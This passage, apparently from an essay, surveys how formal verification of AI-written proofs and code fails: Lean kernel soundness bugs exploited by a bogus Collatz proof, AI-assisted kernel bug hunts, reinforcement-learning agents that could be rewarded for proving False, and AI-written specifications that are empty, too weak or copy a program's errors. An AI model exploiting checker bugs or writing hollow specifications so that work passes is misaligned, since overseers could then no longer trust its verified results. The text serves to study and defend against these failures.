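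nanoda did check that position, but it had a different bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, the old version did not verify the name of the structure's type. Whoever or whatever built the Collatz proof had filled the position that the official kernel ignored with an expression that the old nanoda let through. A fix for nanoda had come out a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the proof. De Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

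The postmortem describes two unrelated faults, although *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) attributes nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots". A third kernel, lean4lean, did share the official kernel's bug. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself, and he copied the bug when he ported the official kernel's code for inductive types.

When faults turn up by chance, two unrelated bugs should almost never coincide in one proof. That estimate doesn't apply here because this proof was fitted to both bugs.

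The other precautions did not help either. The official notice, in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warns that the bug works even through comparator. Checking the list of axioms did not reveal the bug. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reproduced it with a proof that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

Kumar seems to have intended the proof as a demonstration. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that he used it when launching a company built on Candle, a formally verified proof checker, and that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

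### One bogus proof, two kernels

Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that made it possible to prove False. Lean's logic treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable, so the kernel has to stop anyone from extracting ordinary data from a proof. This requires checking whether an expression is a proposition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the kernel sometimes could not simplify the expression's type far enough to tell. It then treated the expression as not being a proposition and skipped the safeguard. The kernel now raises an error in this case.

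nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. The release notes mention only one flaw, so the likeliest reading is that both kernels had it, although different people had written them in different languages. Separate authorship had not kept Knight and Leveson's students from sharing faults either. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

Lean 4.33.1 also fixed a bug in how the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal. The kernel chained these results together, so the result of one equality check could depend on which checks had run before it. This time nanoda rejected the exploits.

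| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in nested types (Collatz) | Accepted the false proof | Old version accepted it through another bug | Had the same bug |
| Unresolved test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it | Believed unaffected |
| Equality results that depended on order | Accepted the false proof | Rejected it | Not reported |
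| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | Exposed | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

Each of the three kernels failed at least once, but no fault in the table is known to have affected current versions of all three, which is a reasonable argument for running several. But four faults are far too few to estimate how the kernels' failures covary, and people found them by looking for weaknesses in the official kernel.

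### Compiler and runtime

The security firm Trail of Bits showed in September 2026 that a proof relying on Lean's compiler can establish a contradiction. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploits a function that extracts part of a string. Lean has a logical definition of this function for use in proofs and a compiled version for speed. On certain extreme inputs, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole original string. A proof that used both could therefore show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

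The kernel was not at fault. It accepted the compiled result because an axiom in the proof allowed it to, and that axiom appeared in the printed list of axioms. A reader who checked the list would have known that the proof depended on the compiler, and comparator disallows `native_decide` in any case. A contributor proposed a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report, and fixing the remaining mismatch took five days.

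The runtime, the code that manages memory and large numbers while Lean runs, is harder to keep out of the trusted code because the official kernel uses it for every proof. The fault in the last row of the table was a counter that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and the resulting corruption could be used to prove False. Lean 4.33.1 also moved to a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. A kernel built on a different runtime and arithmetic library would have given the right answer in both cases.

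When somebody runs a verified program, it depends on the compiler and runtime again. lean-zip is a compression program that ten AI agents built in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with a little under 106 million executions in total.

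Claude found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime. A request for an enormous array could overflow the size calculation, causing the runtime to reserve a tiny block of memory and then write far past its end. The fault affected every version of Lean released up to then. Claude also found that a small archive file with a huge size declared in its header could crash lean-zip, because the code that reads archive headers used that size without checking it. Nobody had proved anything about that code.

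The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the value of the theorems than it first appears, because the fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's language rules largely prevent even in code without proofs. The fuzzers would not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong data without reporting an error. The theorem rules out that failure for data that lean-zip itself compressed.

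### The record of verified code

CompCert, a C compiler, faced a more thorough test. Its developers used Rocq to prove that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Csmith's users compare what different compilers produce from the same program, so they can catch wrong answers as well as crashes. According to the lean-zip post, the testing found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes.

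HACL* is a library of cryptographic code that Firefox and Linux use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes its bugs from 2017 to 2026. The developers wrote 245,000 lines in F*, a language designed for verification, and generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from them. Another 1,800 lines of C came from the translation tool and were not verified. Twice in those nine years, the developers found a mistake in the specification they had been proving the code against. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines, for instance in code for processors that the project did not test on.

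Those lines make up little more than 1% of the generated code. Bhargavan does not count the bugs, and he is hardly neutral as one of the people behind the library, but his account includes his own mistakes. One was in libcrux, a newer Rust library that reuses HACL* code. He had written a fallback routine for certain processors, and his own machine never ran it. Another libcrux bug was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. So far nobody has reported a bug in the parts of libcrux that the team has verified.

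Bhargavan says users must still trust F* itself, the translation tool and the C or Rust compiler, among other things. The proofs also leave out some properties. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because otherwise an attacker can learn the key by timing it. An optimising compiler can introduce timing differences that the programmer was careful to avoid, and the team has no proof that the finished program resists such attacks.

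All of this is good evidence that proofs remove the faults they cover, even when the trusted base is large. F* relies on an automated solver, so its trusted base is much larger than Lean's kernel. But the HACL* and CompCert developers wanted correct code and had no interest in fooling their tools.

### Kernel bugs when AI systems look for them

*The Industrialization of Noise* concludes from the summer of 2026 that AI-generated proofs, in large enough numbers, break the checkers that are supposed to guarantee the truth. Defenders of proof checking reply that kernel bugs are few, and that developers fix them quickly and in public view. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, takes a middle position in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes that Lean code is an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs some tests before anyone relies on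 it.

None of the kernel failures described above began as an honest mistake. To exploit the Collatz bug, someone had to use metaprogramming to send a malformed definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected it. An AI that misreads a theorem or drops a minus sign does not do this by accident. The kernel's record is still excellent against mistakes that a designing AI and a reviewing AI both make.

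A kernel's record of long use is weaker evidence of its soundness when something is searching for flaws to exploit. A missing check does no harm to valid proofs, so Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, can pass a faulty kernel for years without revealing the fault. Its 2.5 million lines show that the kernel accepts valid proofs, but they are little evidence that it rejects unusual invalid ones. AI systems have begun to produce such proofs. In March 2026 Stérin set Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False in Rocq, Lean, nanoda and lean4lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploit worked only inside the kernel's own process, so it did not affect comparator.

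After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several more faults. The notes for 4.33.1 and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) together list at least seven soundness bugs that the developers fixed between 22 July and 21 August, which makes it hard to call such bugs "few". The search may now have found most of the easy ones, but de Moura said of the Collatz report, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted by Brossard).

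The bugs became public because the people who found them wanted them fixed. The Collatz bug has an entry in the international catalogue of security vulnerabilities (Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*). Bugs that turn up during training might not be made public. In reinforcement learning, AI companies reward a model when Lean accepts its proof, so a model that uses a bug to prove False gets the same reward as it would for a real proof. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, state, "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut."

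*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two Lean users. Max predicts that within a year, an AI-generated proof of some significant result will pass comparator and hold up for at least 48 hours while experienced Lean programmers examine it, before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw could be a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, bets against this, though he expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. He argues that cheats are brittle. Comparator's exported file can't run code, so experts can safely inspect it in many ways, and the malformed definition in the Collatz proof produced an error as soon as someone wrote it out as ordinary source code.

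Thomas may well be right about famous conjectures. People are suspicious of a disproof of Collatz, and someone found what was wrong with this one within three days. But everybody expects a billing module to be proved to meet its specification, so few experts will discuss the proof. AI-designed software therefore has to rely more on automatic checks.

The repairs were fast, but a repair protects only later proofs, and users have to recheck the old ones. They can do this because the proof file does not change, so every future kernel can examine it again. That makes it harder for a cheat to stay hidden for long, but it does little to help a company that shipped the software in the meantime. Rechecking can also take a lot of computing resources. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes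 of memory. According to *ProofVMM* (2026), his tests for a headline proof include a pass by an independent kernel. In November he noted that people had not yet carried out all of the tests on many of the Lean-backed papers that OpenAI had released the month before.

The sandbox needs the same scepticism as the proof assistant's kernel. Comparator's sandbox depends on Linux, and OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run of the company's security AI confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could let a user with limited access take control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw, and generated a patch for each.

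Lean's developers have responded by adding kernels. Since October 2026, one command rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The most interesting of the four is con-leche, because Claude wrote both the kernel and a proof of its consistency, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean team. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False. If the theorem holds, the kernel has no programming mistakes of the kind that caused the Collatz case.

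Although AI wrote both the checker and its proof, the official kernel accepted the proof, so a false proof would have needed a soundness bug in that kernel to get through. The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. It also does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, under the name con-ron, and proved with a separate tool that the translation follows the same algorithm. A runtime fault is unlikely to affect both versions, but a mistake in the consistency theorem would. For catching such a mistake, nanoda is a better second check than con-ron because it shares neither the algorithm nor the proof.

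De Moura concedes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has passed 50 million lines. Adding kernels also does not check whether a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. In December 2026, Karazoupis submitted a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture to comparator's public website (*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It correctly passed all six kernel checks, because the proof was valid for the statement as written.

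## Specifications written by AI

Karazoupis misstated Goldbach's conjecture on purpose, but a language model that writes specifications for ordinary software can misstate a requirement by accident, and the proof will be just as valid. Checking the proof with more kernels would not catch the error, because a kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the informal one, as *SemantEq* (2026) points out.

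### Four faults

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A specification in Dafny for finding the largest number in a list could look like this:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall x :: x in a ==> x <= m
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which state what must be true of the result. Here `m` must be in the list, and no number in the list may exceed it.

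If a model leaves out both `ensures` lines, the program has no postcondition. Dafny still checks that the program terminates and doesn't read past the end of the list, but one that always returns 0 passes. A Lean file can also compile without proving its theorems. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues) tests whether AI agents can turn Python programs into Lean files that contain real verification. The Stanford launch post for the benchmark shows a file that defines addition, passes two small tests and contains two theorems named for correctness and commutativity. The file compiles, but both theorems have the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof.

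A postcondition can also be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives an example for the same task in which the postcondition is named `MaxCorrect` but requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] meets it. Weak postconditions are often harder to spot than this. For instance, without the line `ensures m in a`, a program could return one more than the largest number.

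*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a maximum, so there is one point x where its value is at least as high as at every point y. If the formal version swaps the order, so that for every y there is an x where the value is at least as high, it becomes trivial, because x can be y itself.

A third fault is a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy. If the specification above also had the line `requires |a| == 0`, the list would have to be both empty and non-empty. No such list exists, so no input could violate the specification, and Dafny would accept any program. Other Dafny code that called the method would expose the fault, because Dafny makes callers prove the preconditions, but no verified code calls the outermost part of a system, so a fault there would not be caught this way.

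*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) describes a false reasoning step that became provable when Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematical prose into Lean, translated it. The original step assumed that 3^x = 5 and concluded that 3^(x+2) = 45. The researchers made the step false by changing 45 to 51. Kimina had correctly made x a real number (about 1.46) when translating the original step, but it made x a natural number when translating the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean could prove the false claim from this impossible assumption.

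A precondition can also wrongly exclude some valid inputs without excluding all of them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification requires every entry to be strictly larger than the one before it, which excludes lists with repeated numbers. A program can pass verification against this specification and still return the wrong position when a number occurs twice.

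Contradictory specifications may be fairly rare. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), on a verifier for existing programming languages, reports that only a small fraction of the specifications written by language models were logically inconsistent. Most of the faulty specifications either did not compile or were not detailed enough for a proof.

The fourth fault is a formula that accurately expresses a misread requirement. Suppose a maintenance engineer asks for the largest deviation in a list of temperature readings. For [−9, 4] the engineer wants −9, because the size of the deviation matters regardless of its sign. The model writes the Dafny specification above, which follows the literal meaning of "largest" and gives 4. The formula is complete, and a reviewer who reads only the formula won't find anything wrong with it. The specification that put every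 ad in every feed had this fault.

Specifications that require too much of the result usually do less harm than those that require too little. They cause correct programs to fail verification, and somebody then has to find out why.

### How often postconditions are missing or weak

Vempaty and colleagues measured how much assurance the word "verified" gives in a 2025 system by Li and colleagues, in which a language model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. They rebuilt the system, ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises, with ten attempts per exercise, and reported the results at three levels.

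| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: Dafny accepts the program (share of attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: it has at least one postcondition (share of accepted programs) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Level 3: a postcondition refers to a separately defined specification (share of accepted programs) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

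On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had a postcondition that used a definition from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a specification without such a postcondition isn't necessarily empty. A postcondition written directly into the program, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, can be complete and still fail Level 3. Level 3 also accepts a named definition that is always true.

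Level 2 is more informative because it shows that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had not proved that they return the right result.

The model had little reason to write postconditions, because the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original system, did not ask for any. The prompt's worked example has none either. It gives the expected outputs as `expect` statements, which Dafny checks at run time but assumes during verification. The researchers therefore blame how people report such results and do not consider the system defective. Their figures show how little Dafny's acceptance can guarantee, but they are poor evidence of how well Opus 4.7 writes specifications when asked.

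Vempaty and colleagues also built a system, VCG, which accepts a component only if it passes Level 3. On two sets of Rust programming exercises, VCG produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 124 (11.5%) and 229 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. These failures could have come from faulty specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, faults in the code that ran the tests, or incorrect expected outputs. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so these percentages do not estimate how many specifications were faulty.

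Programs that passed the hidden tests could still have faulty specifications. In the second set, 1,316 programs passed those tests, and the researchers put them through a stricter series of checks. One check ran the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs, and another compared the precondition with the intended one. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed every check. In most of the others, the code was probably better than its specification. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this because it runs the program but not the specification.

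### How often formal statements are unfaithful

Models write better specifications when that is the task, but they still make many mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Their main system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and see Lean's error messages. 87.2% of its statements compiled, which means only that they were well-formed Lean. Two AI judges from different companies graded the statements for faithfulness, and both gave high grades to 57.7% of them.

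Three people reviewed the 67 statements that compiled but did not satisfy the judges, and by majority vote they confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the compiling statements were unfaithful. One came from the theorem that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's version looks the same, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but does not contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. A reader who didn't know this convention would probably miss the error.

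Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 write more statements that the judges accepted, but also more that compiled and were rejected. With no tools, the model produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. The model kept revising until Lean reported no errors, but Lean does not detect whether a statement is faithful to its intended meaning.

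These rates are already out of date for the strongest models. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote statements that compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83.3% of the statements from each. Two AI reviewers examined the 54 it rejected and classed only four as translation errors. However, one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, and nobody reviewed the accepted statements. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have been trained on them. Even so, the best models now seem to misstate textbook theorems only occasionally. Requirements for new software are likely to be harder to formalize, since they are often vague and nobody has formalized them before.

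Textbook theorems are also nearly always true, whereas an assessor has to deal with claims that may be false. Cornish and colleagues tested translation models on 12,784 correct reasoning steps and a version of each with a planted error. A faithful translation of a false step is a false formal statement, but all four specialised translation models often produced a provable statement instead, as Kimina did with 3^x = 5. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction, and suggest that it is a side effect of training models to produce statements that Lean can prove. Goedel, the specialised model that handled correct steps best, was also the most prone to it. General-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less.

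In software, a model may also be given the program before it writes the specification. Models given buggy code write more tests that confirm the bug. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in specifications. They gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. For 903 incorrect programs, each model wrote a faithful specification only about a quarter of the time.

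A wrong program passed verification in 185 cases across the three models. The specification had copied the program's error in 111 of these cases and was too weak to expose it in the other 74, according to the researchers' automatic classification. That classification agreed only moderately with human labels, so the split is approximate.

Their counts also show how reliable a successful verification was. With specifications by GPT-5.5, 126 of the 500 correct programs passed verification, as did 33 of the 903 wrong ones. With GPT-5.4-mini, 73 correct programs and 83 wrong ones passed, so a program that passed was more likely to be wrong than right. These proportions depend on the benchmark's mix of nearly two wrong programs for every correct one. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which probably made the results worse.

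Hiding the code would stop a model from copying its errors, but a verifier needs details that depend on the code, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats. When the models saw only the requirement and the function's signature, 9.3% of the correct programs verified, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the code. Wang and colleagues also had the model write the pre- and postconditions from the requirement alone, then add the other details after seeing the code. This made almost no difference for wrong programs. When they also let the model revise using the verifier's results, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%.

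### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A formal proof can also differ from the prose argument it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. It consisted of a prose paper and a Lean proof, which the company described as a formalization of the paper's results.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of the theorem does not confirm the prose argument, because the two differ in places. They give two examples, which they found with the help of GPT-6 Astra and checked by hand. They accept that the theorem has been proved in Lean, and they do not claim that the prose argument is wrong.

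One is a lemma about reversing a derivative. If F is a function on a two-dimensional periodic surface and N is a derivative in a fixed direction, then N⁻¹F is the function whose derivative in that direction is F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is slightly weaker.

A reader can check the paper's bound by hand. A function with m + 4 bounded derivatives has Fourier coefficients that shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4), where k is the frequency. Taking m derivatives of the result removes m powers of decay, and N⁻¹ removes one more. That leaves (1 + |k|)^−3, and in two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite. The mismatch therefore does not indicate a mistake in the paper. The lemma proved in Lean is weaker than the paper's, but it was enough for the theorem.

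In the other example, a bound on how pressure contributes to the flow of energy, the Lean proof diverges further from the paper. It uses a different argument and reaches a different bound, which includes an extra quantity. Neither bound can easily replace the other. Verifying the Lean version provides no evidence for the paper's version, which needs ordinary peer review.

How much this matters depends on what a reader wants to use. Anyone who needs only the blow-up theorem can rely on Lean, provided its formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's pressure bound can't. Engineers would have a similar problem if an AI gave them a verified program with a prose explanation of why it is safe, because the proof would not cover the explanation.

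Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the way AI systems produce formal proofs. The system starts from the prose and revises its Lean text until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process checks whether the Lean proof still makes the original argument. In a small demonstration, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a proof that factorised it wrongly, as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model found the right factors and returned a valid proof, so someone who saw only that Lean accepted it could have concluded that the original proof was correct.

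They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, so no algorithm can translate every possible text faithfully. The proof does not establish how often a model will mistranslate the texts people actually write.

### Checking the specification itself

The most direct check is to run the specification on examples. Agarwal and colleagues did this for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They extended a tool that turns Verus specifications into runnable code, and asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. In the search example, the list might be [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the target 20. A specification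 that accepts position 3 is too weak, because the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero.

Many of the wrong outputs came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's solutions, and these made a large difference. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should for 76.6% of the problems, but only 57.8% of its specifications also rejected everything they should. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8% of its specifications passing all tests. Writing a specification was often harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification.

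Contest problems come with an unusually good set of examples that many people have tried to break, but a company commissioning a new billing system would have to write its own. If the model that misread the requirement also writes the examples, they will contain the same error. Even a good set of examples is finite, so passing them all does not prove that a specification is faithful to the requirement.

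It is cheaper to have another AI check the specification. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own faulty specifications, it accepted 49 of 191 (26%). Zhang and colleagues got better results with two AI judges from different companies. An expert confirmed 67 of the 70 sampled statements that both judges had accepted.

Their study also shows why the judges' rejections become less useful as models improve. Let e be the share of statements that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful statements that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

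e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If a check wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, and 30% of the statements are unfaithful, then 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% of the statements are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%. Reviewers would then spend most of their time on false alarms and might stop looking carefully.

Developers can also test a specification by introducing small errors into a correct program and checking whether the specification rejects each altered version. A specification with no postcondition rejects none of them, and one with a weak postcondition accepts some. This test depends on having a program that is known to be correct. If the program and its specification share a misreading, the specification can get a perfect score by accepting the original and rejecting every altered version, even though both are wrong.

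Where a human-written specification exists, a proof assistant can check whether the AI's version is equivalent to it. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, scores models this way. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit the benchmark and found that 80 of the human-written specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. For 13 other tasks, the human specification was sound, but the requirement had another reasonable reading, so a model could fail by choosing it.

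Two specifications can also be equivalent when both are wrong. CLEVER counts any two specifications that no program can satisfy as equivalent, regardless of their content. In a few other cases, an agent proved its specification equivalent to a flawed human one because both contained the same mistake. A failed proof of equivalence is also only weak evidence that two specifications differ. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of Lean statements that their judges had accepted as translations of the same sentence, and an automatic search proved only 113 pairs equivalent.

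These are serious problems for scoring models, but comparing specifications is still a good way to find mistakes. It exposed far more of the flawed specifications than attempts to write verified programs did. The strongest agent proved programs correct against 34 of CLEVER's flawed specifications, and those proofs gave no sign of the flaws. A failed attempt to prove that two specifications by different authors are equivalent at least gives someone a reason to read both.

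Translating the specification back into prose lets people who can't read Lean or Dafny compare it with what they asked for. Bastounis and colleagues object that the reverse translation may be unfaithful too, and that someone still has to compare the two texts. A model could also describe what the specification was meant to say and omit its errors. This risk is probably greater if the model is given the original requirement, so it should be given only the formal text.

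Clover, a system Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, checks whether a program and its specification are consistent. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it detects weak specifications by reconstructing code from them. If the specification leaves something out, the reconstructed program may behave differently from the original. But a model reconstructing its own program may fill the gap with the same assumption it made the first time, so the two programs agree despite the omission.

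The remaining option is for people to write the specification and keep it short. CLEVER shows that this does not guarantee a correct specification, since people wrote its 80 flawed ones for small, well-known exercises. In 48 of them, the mistake was in how the author expressed the idea in Lean. For example, fifteen used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Running a specification on a few examples can catch many mistakes of this sort.

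If people write the top-level theorem for a large system, AI can write the intermediate specifications, because an intermediate specification that is too weak makes the final proof fail. The weaker lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof did no harm because it was still strong enough to prove the theorem. But the top-level theorem has to include everything that matters. For example, a program that leaves the data unchanged instead of compressing it would also satisfy lean-zip's theorem about recovering the original.

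## Model checkers and AI-written models of a system

Dafny verifies the program itself, but a model checker usually works on a separate model that somebody has to write. A wrong property is as harmful here as in a proof, and if the model is wrong, a correct verdict about it may not apply to the real system.

### A lock with nine states

Suppose two processes, A and B, share a file and must not write to it at the same time. Each has a flag that the other can read. In *Verification*, Finkbeiner, Faymonville and Gerke (2011) gave students a tentative lock to check, in which a process waits until the other's flag is down, raises its own, does its work and then lowers its flag.

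In a slightly simplified description, each process is in one of three positions: *checking* the other's flag, *ready* to raise its own, or *inside*, with its flag up and the file in use. A state of the whole system consists of both positions and both flags. Three positions and two flag settings make six combinations for one process and 36 for two. But each flag is up only while its owner is inside, so just nine of the 36 can occur.

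A transition is one step by one process. The property to check is that A and B are never both inside. This is a safety property, meaning that it rules out some bad event. An explicit-state model checker starts from the initial state, lists every state one transition away, then every new state one transition further, and so on. For this lock it finds two new states after one step, three after two steps, two after three, and the last one after four. In that last state both processes are inside. The checker returns the path that led there, which is called a counterexample:

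| Step | Event | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | checking | checking |
| 1 | A sees that B's flag is down | ready | checking |
| 2 | B sees that A's flag is down | ready | ready |
| 3 | A raises its flag and enters | inside | ready |
| 4 | B raises its flag and enters | inside | inside |

An obvious repair is for each process to raise its own flag before checking the other's, as in Forge's *Going Beyond Assertions*. None of the system's eight reachable states then has both processes inside, so the property holds. But in one of those states, both flags are up and each process waits forever for the other. The safety property allows this, so the checker reports it only if it also looks for deadlocks. A common solution is to add a shared variable that records whose turn it is. Norvell (2009) draws such a lock, with at least 30 reachable states, in *Concurrent Programming*.

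### State explosion and bounds

If each of *n* processes can be in any of three positions, the system can have up to 3ⁿ states, which is 59,049 for ten processes and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Ten messages that may or may not have arrived can also multiply the total by 1,024. Engineers call this growth state explosion. According to *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), going from three servers to five can make a search impractical.

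A bounded model checker avoids listing the states. It expresses the question of whether a violation can occur after exactly *k* steps as a logical formula, and passes the formula to a solver:

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

The solver looks for states s₀ to sₖ such that s₀ is an initial state, one transition leads from each state to the next, and the last state violates the property. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the checker raises *k* by one and searches again, until *k* reaches a bound the user has set.

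For the first lock, the formula has no solution when *k* is from 0 to 3, but has one when *k* is 4. A user who set the bound at 3 would find no error in a lock that doesn't work. A bound of 4 is enough to reach all nine states, but engineers seldom know the corresponding number for a large system. Solvers can often handle much bigger models than explicit search can, but they are less predictable. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* warns that a simple change to a formula can turn a check of less than a second into one that times out.

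Many models of this kind are written in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems, and engineers check them with TLC, an explicit-state tool. Besides the number of steps, whoever sets up a TLC run decides how many servers there are and how often they may crash. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that writes TLA+ models of existing programs and checks them. One of its models of Etcd, a widely used database, sets the number of crashes to zero to focus the search on outdated reads. That is a sensible choice, but if TLC finds no errors in this model, the result does not rule out errors that involve crashes.

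### Unexpected orderings

Model checking removes an error that an AI designer and an AI reviewer are likely to share, which is considering only the orders of events that seem natural. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that subtle bugs survived Amazon's design reviews, code reviews and stress tests. One reason it gives is that people are poor at judging how likely "extremely rare" combinations of events are in a system that handles millions of requests per second. Language models learned from what people wrote, so they may well have the same weakness, though that is a conjecture. An exhaustive search covers every order that the model of the system allows, whether or not it seems plausible.

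*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe et al., 2024) reports such a fault in CCF, a Microsoft platform for cloud services. CCF's servers elect a leader by majority vote. While the group of servers is changing, a leader should need separate majorities in the old and new groups, but CCF counted the votes of both groups together. For example, the old group might be servers 1, 2 and 3, and the new group servers 3, 4 and 5. If servers 1 and 2 have not yet received notice of the change, they can elect one leader with two votes out of three, while the other three servers elect a second with three votes out of five. TLC found the fault after 48 hours on a machine with 128 processor cores.

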